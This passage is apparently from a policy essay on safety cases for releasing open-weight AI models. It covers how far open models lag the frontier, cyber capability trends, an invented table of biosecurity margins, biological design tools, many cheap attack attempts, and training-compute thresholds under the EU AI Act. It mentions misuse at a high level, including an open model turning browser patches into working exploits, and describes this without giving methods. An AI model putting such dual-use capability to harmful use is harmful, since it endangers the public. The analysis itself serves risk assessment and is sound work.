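| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
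| Raschka, December 2026 | General scores, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The true lag could be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It concludes that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting could lower the scores. Because the developer bears the burden of proof, a safety case should use the shorter estimates unless there is good evidence for the longer ones.

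#### What a few months mean

If open-weight models lag the best closed models by a certain number of months, we should expect an open-weight model to cross a danger threshold about that long after the best closed model does. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put open-weight models at the same level between August and November 2026. These dates are an extrapolation, since AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps.

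By the end of October there was evidence that open-weight models could do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier at the time.

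The lag can also be expressed as a difference in what models can do. AISI uses a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the horizon for cyber tasks at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If that trend holds, the frontier is ahead by a factor of

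2^(L / 4.7)

If the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by four months, the closed models can do tasks 1.8 times as long. With a lag of seven months, the factor is 2.8. So if the best closed models could reliably do ten-hour tasks, the best open-weight models could do tasks of about three and a half to five and a half hours. Both groups would then have passed a danger threshold of three hours, but only the closed models would have passed one of eight hours.

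Some tests show a smaller gap. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which relays a report by WIRED, the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, compared with 81% for a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved customers. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that restricting such abilities to well-meaning users was no longer possible. AISI's estimates suggest that restrictions still gave defenders some extra months, but that delay doesn't help a developer argue that an open-weight model near the frontier is incapable.

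None of these estimates measures the lag in biology specifically. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024, and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. Fine-tuned gpt-oss also beat experts on long written answers in August 2025, which fits a lag of about a year. By then OpenAI was already treating one of its hosted models as High in biology. The lag may be longer in biology than in other fields, but more than a year has passed since then, so the developer of a leading open-weight model can't assume that the model is still below High.

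#### Small files and small capabilities

A small model is also not necessarily a less capable one. *Beyond the Binary* reports that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others. Size is a rough guide to capability among models of the same age, but smaller models improve quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics processor trailed the frontier by a year or less on several tests of general ability.

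If small models keep improving at their recent rate, a model that fits on a home computer in 2027 will match some of the best models of 2026. A developer can't show that a model is harmless from its file size, or reuse an old safety case for a new model with the same number of parameters.

### Two safety cases side by side

Two hypothetical developers want to show that their models could not give meaningful help with a biological attack. One has a small general model, well below the level at which frontier companies began to worry about biological risk. The other has a model five months behind the frontier. Both use the same test, scored from 0 to 100, with a danger threshold of 50 that already accounts for open release. The numbers in the table are invented. Each row after the first adds one allowance to the running total.

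| Premise | Small general model | Model five months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile fine-tuning with tools does not bring the model to 50 | 12 | 40 |
| It would still be below 50 if the test missed 6 points | 18 | 46 |
| It would still be below 50 after a year of better scaffolding and prompts, worth 3 points | 21 | 49 |
| It would still be below 50 after ten years of such gains, worth 10 points in all | 28 | 56, so the case fails here |
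| It would still be below 50 after further training on a $5 million budget, worth 12 points for the small model and 8 for the other | 40 | 64 |
| Conclusion | The margin is large enough | The developer has not shown that the model is safe |

The model near the frontier passes the tests, and would still pass with a one-year allowance for better scaffolding, but the safety argument fails at the premise about ten years of improvement. A provider that kept this model on its own servers could defend its use for the first year and then review the decision. A publisher decides only once, and that decision has to be right for as long as people might use the copies.

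Better testing wouldn't be enough to make this case succeed, because the final total would be 58 even with no test error. The developer would have to lower the model's worst-case capability, for instance with data filtering that survives hostile training, or show that the gains from scaffolding will be much smaller. In cybersecurity, the argument for a model this close to the frontier might already fail at the first premise.

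The small model ends with 10 points to spare, but its case also depends on forecasts. The figure for further training is the easiest to check. If the model cost $100,000 to train, testers with $5 million can spend 50 times that amount on improving it, which would in effect show how much dangerous ability a model of that size can hold. Nobody could afford to do the same with a frontier model. Developers of small models therefore have an advantage, because they can test the worst case directly instead of estimating it.

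The ten-year figure for scaffolding is harder to support. Tests on older models would help, but methods with no precedent today may appear in 2033. The developer can also argue that stronger models will be available by then and that attackers will prefer them. That argument addresses only the risk the release adds, but it is still a useful backup because an error in the forecast would probably do little harm.

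The argument that a small model is safe to release is therefore plausible if the model is weak in every dangerous field and the argument covers only catastrophic misuse. However, some small models are capable in at least one dangerous field, and some harms don't involve catastrophic misuse.

### Specialised models

A biological design tool is a model trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences. A scientist specifies a property, such as binding to a certain molecule, and the tool proposes sequences that might have it. Researchers use these tools to design enzymes and medicines. They could also help someone alter a toxin or a virus.

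A specialized design tool can't write an email and would score close to zero on a general capability index, but in its own field it may be better than any general model. Academic groups often publish such tools openly, so there may be no stronger closed model. In that case, an attacker would have no better starting point, and the argument that nobody would choose a weak model would fail.

Buhl and colleagues focus on general-purpose frontier systems, but mention that biological design tools might also need safety cases. The condition c + e + g < D still applies to these tools, as long as the developer measures all four terms in each tool's field. The main concern is usually a trained biologist who could use a tool to make something worse than existing pathogens, because a novice would not know what to do with a list of protein sequences. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about helping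 novices create known threats, so it would not cover that danger.

General models make the division between novices and experts less reliable. A general model that can operate a design tool and explain its output might give a less skilled person some of the benefit an expert would get from the tool. The tool and the model could each pass a separate safety test but fail when tested together. Developers of design tools should therefore test them with a capable general model attached, and repeat the test when much better general models appear.

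Data filtering could help, since a developer can leave the sequences of dangerous viruses out of the training data. But many viral genomes are public, so an attacker might restore the missing material by fine-tuning. The developer would have to test how well the filtering withstands such fine-tuning before relying on it in the safety case.

### Many cheap copies

A model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous if attackers can run it thousands of times. In AISI's price comparison, a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If each DeepSeek run independently had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 would succeed is 1 − 0.97⁷¹ ≈ 88%.

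Repeated attempts are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold per year for frontier models. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 25 to 100 times as many attempts after two years. Part of the fall comes from newer, more efficient models, so the cost of running a particular older model falls more slowly.

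The 88% figure is too high if the copies repeat one another's mistakes, and extra copies don't help if the model lacks an ability that the task requires. The attacker also needs a way to recognise success. In hacking this is often easy, because the attacker can see whether the attack opened the system. In biology, checking each answer may take weeks in a laboratory, and the attacker may learn little from one failed experiment about which instruction was wrong.

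Copies can also divide a task, with one planning the work and others carrying out the parts. This helps if the task is difficult only because it has many easy parts, but not if an essential part is too hard for every copy.

A safety case should therefore define worst-case capability for a total budget. The developer could report how many tasks the model solved when testers spent $10,000 on each, rather than reporting that it solved 2% of them in one attempt. The developer could also estimate how many it would solve if prices fell by a factor of 100. For small models, this estimate may be the more important figure, because the low cost of repeated attempts is one of their main advantages for an attacker.

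### Serious harm short of catastrophe

Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk by examples such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the limit in their sketch applies to events with at least 1,000 deaths. An attack that closed a region's hospitals for a week and killed 50 people would not count under either definition, and neither would a thousand separate frauds that each ruined one family.

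A small model can contribute to serious harm without posing a catastrophic risk. Casper and colleagues link modified image generators to synthetic child sexual abuse material. A developer could easily make a safety case about catastrophes for these generators, because they can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a power station, but that case would do nothing to protect the victims.

Cybersecurity is harder to classify. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026. He writes that the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise that month, but he also sees the heavy demand on incident responders as a sign that the system is working. Disclosing a flaw is part of fixing it, so the number of disclosures does not measure harm. But dozens of serious break-ins could cause great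 damage even if none of them met the threshold for a catastrophe.

A developer that writes only a catastrophe case should state that the case covers nothing else. To cover lesser harms, it needs a separate objective and different evidence. That evidence is in one respect easier to gather, because police, hospitals and charities record frauds and abuse images, while catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. A developer can also study what happened after the release of similar models. For image generators, that record is likely to make the argument for release harder to sustain, because these models have already harmed people and could harm more without becoming more capable.

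### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Regulators need a way to decide, before anyone has tested a model, whether it requires close attention. The EU AI Act uses training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The threshold matters to open-weight developers because the Act exempts openly licensed models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk.

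Compute is a practical measure of capability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on how well testers bring out the model's abilities. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls as training methods improve, as Epoch AI's estimates show.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
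| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

GPT-4 is above the Act's compute threshold and Kimi K2.5 is well below it, although Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher. Kimi K2.5 also scores within two points of GPT-5, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated compute. A regulator that looked only at compute would examine the weakest model in the table and overlook one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2026. The Commission can correct this by designating individual models, but it has to designate an open-weight model before release to prevent anything.

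With the same training compute, a model can also do more if it reasons for longer, makes many attempts or has better scaffolding. A training total below 10²⁵ operations is therefore very weak evidence that a model falls below a danger threshold, though a developer can still use training compute to decide how urgently the model needs testing.

The measure is least suitable for specialised models. The Act's presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover a typical biological design tool. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model can be dangerous in one field. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.
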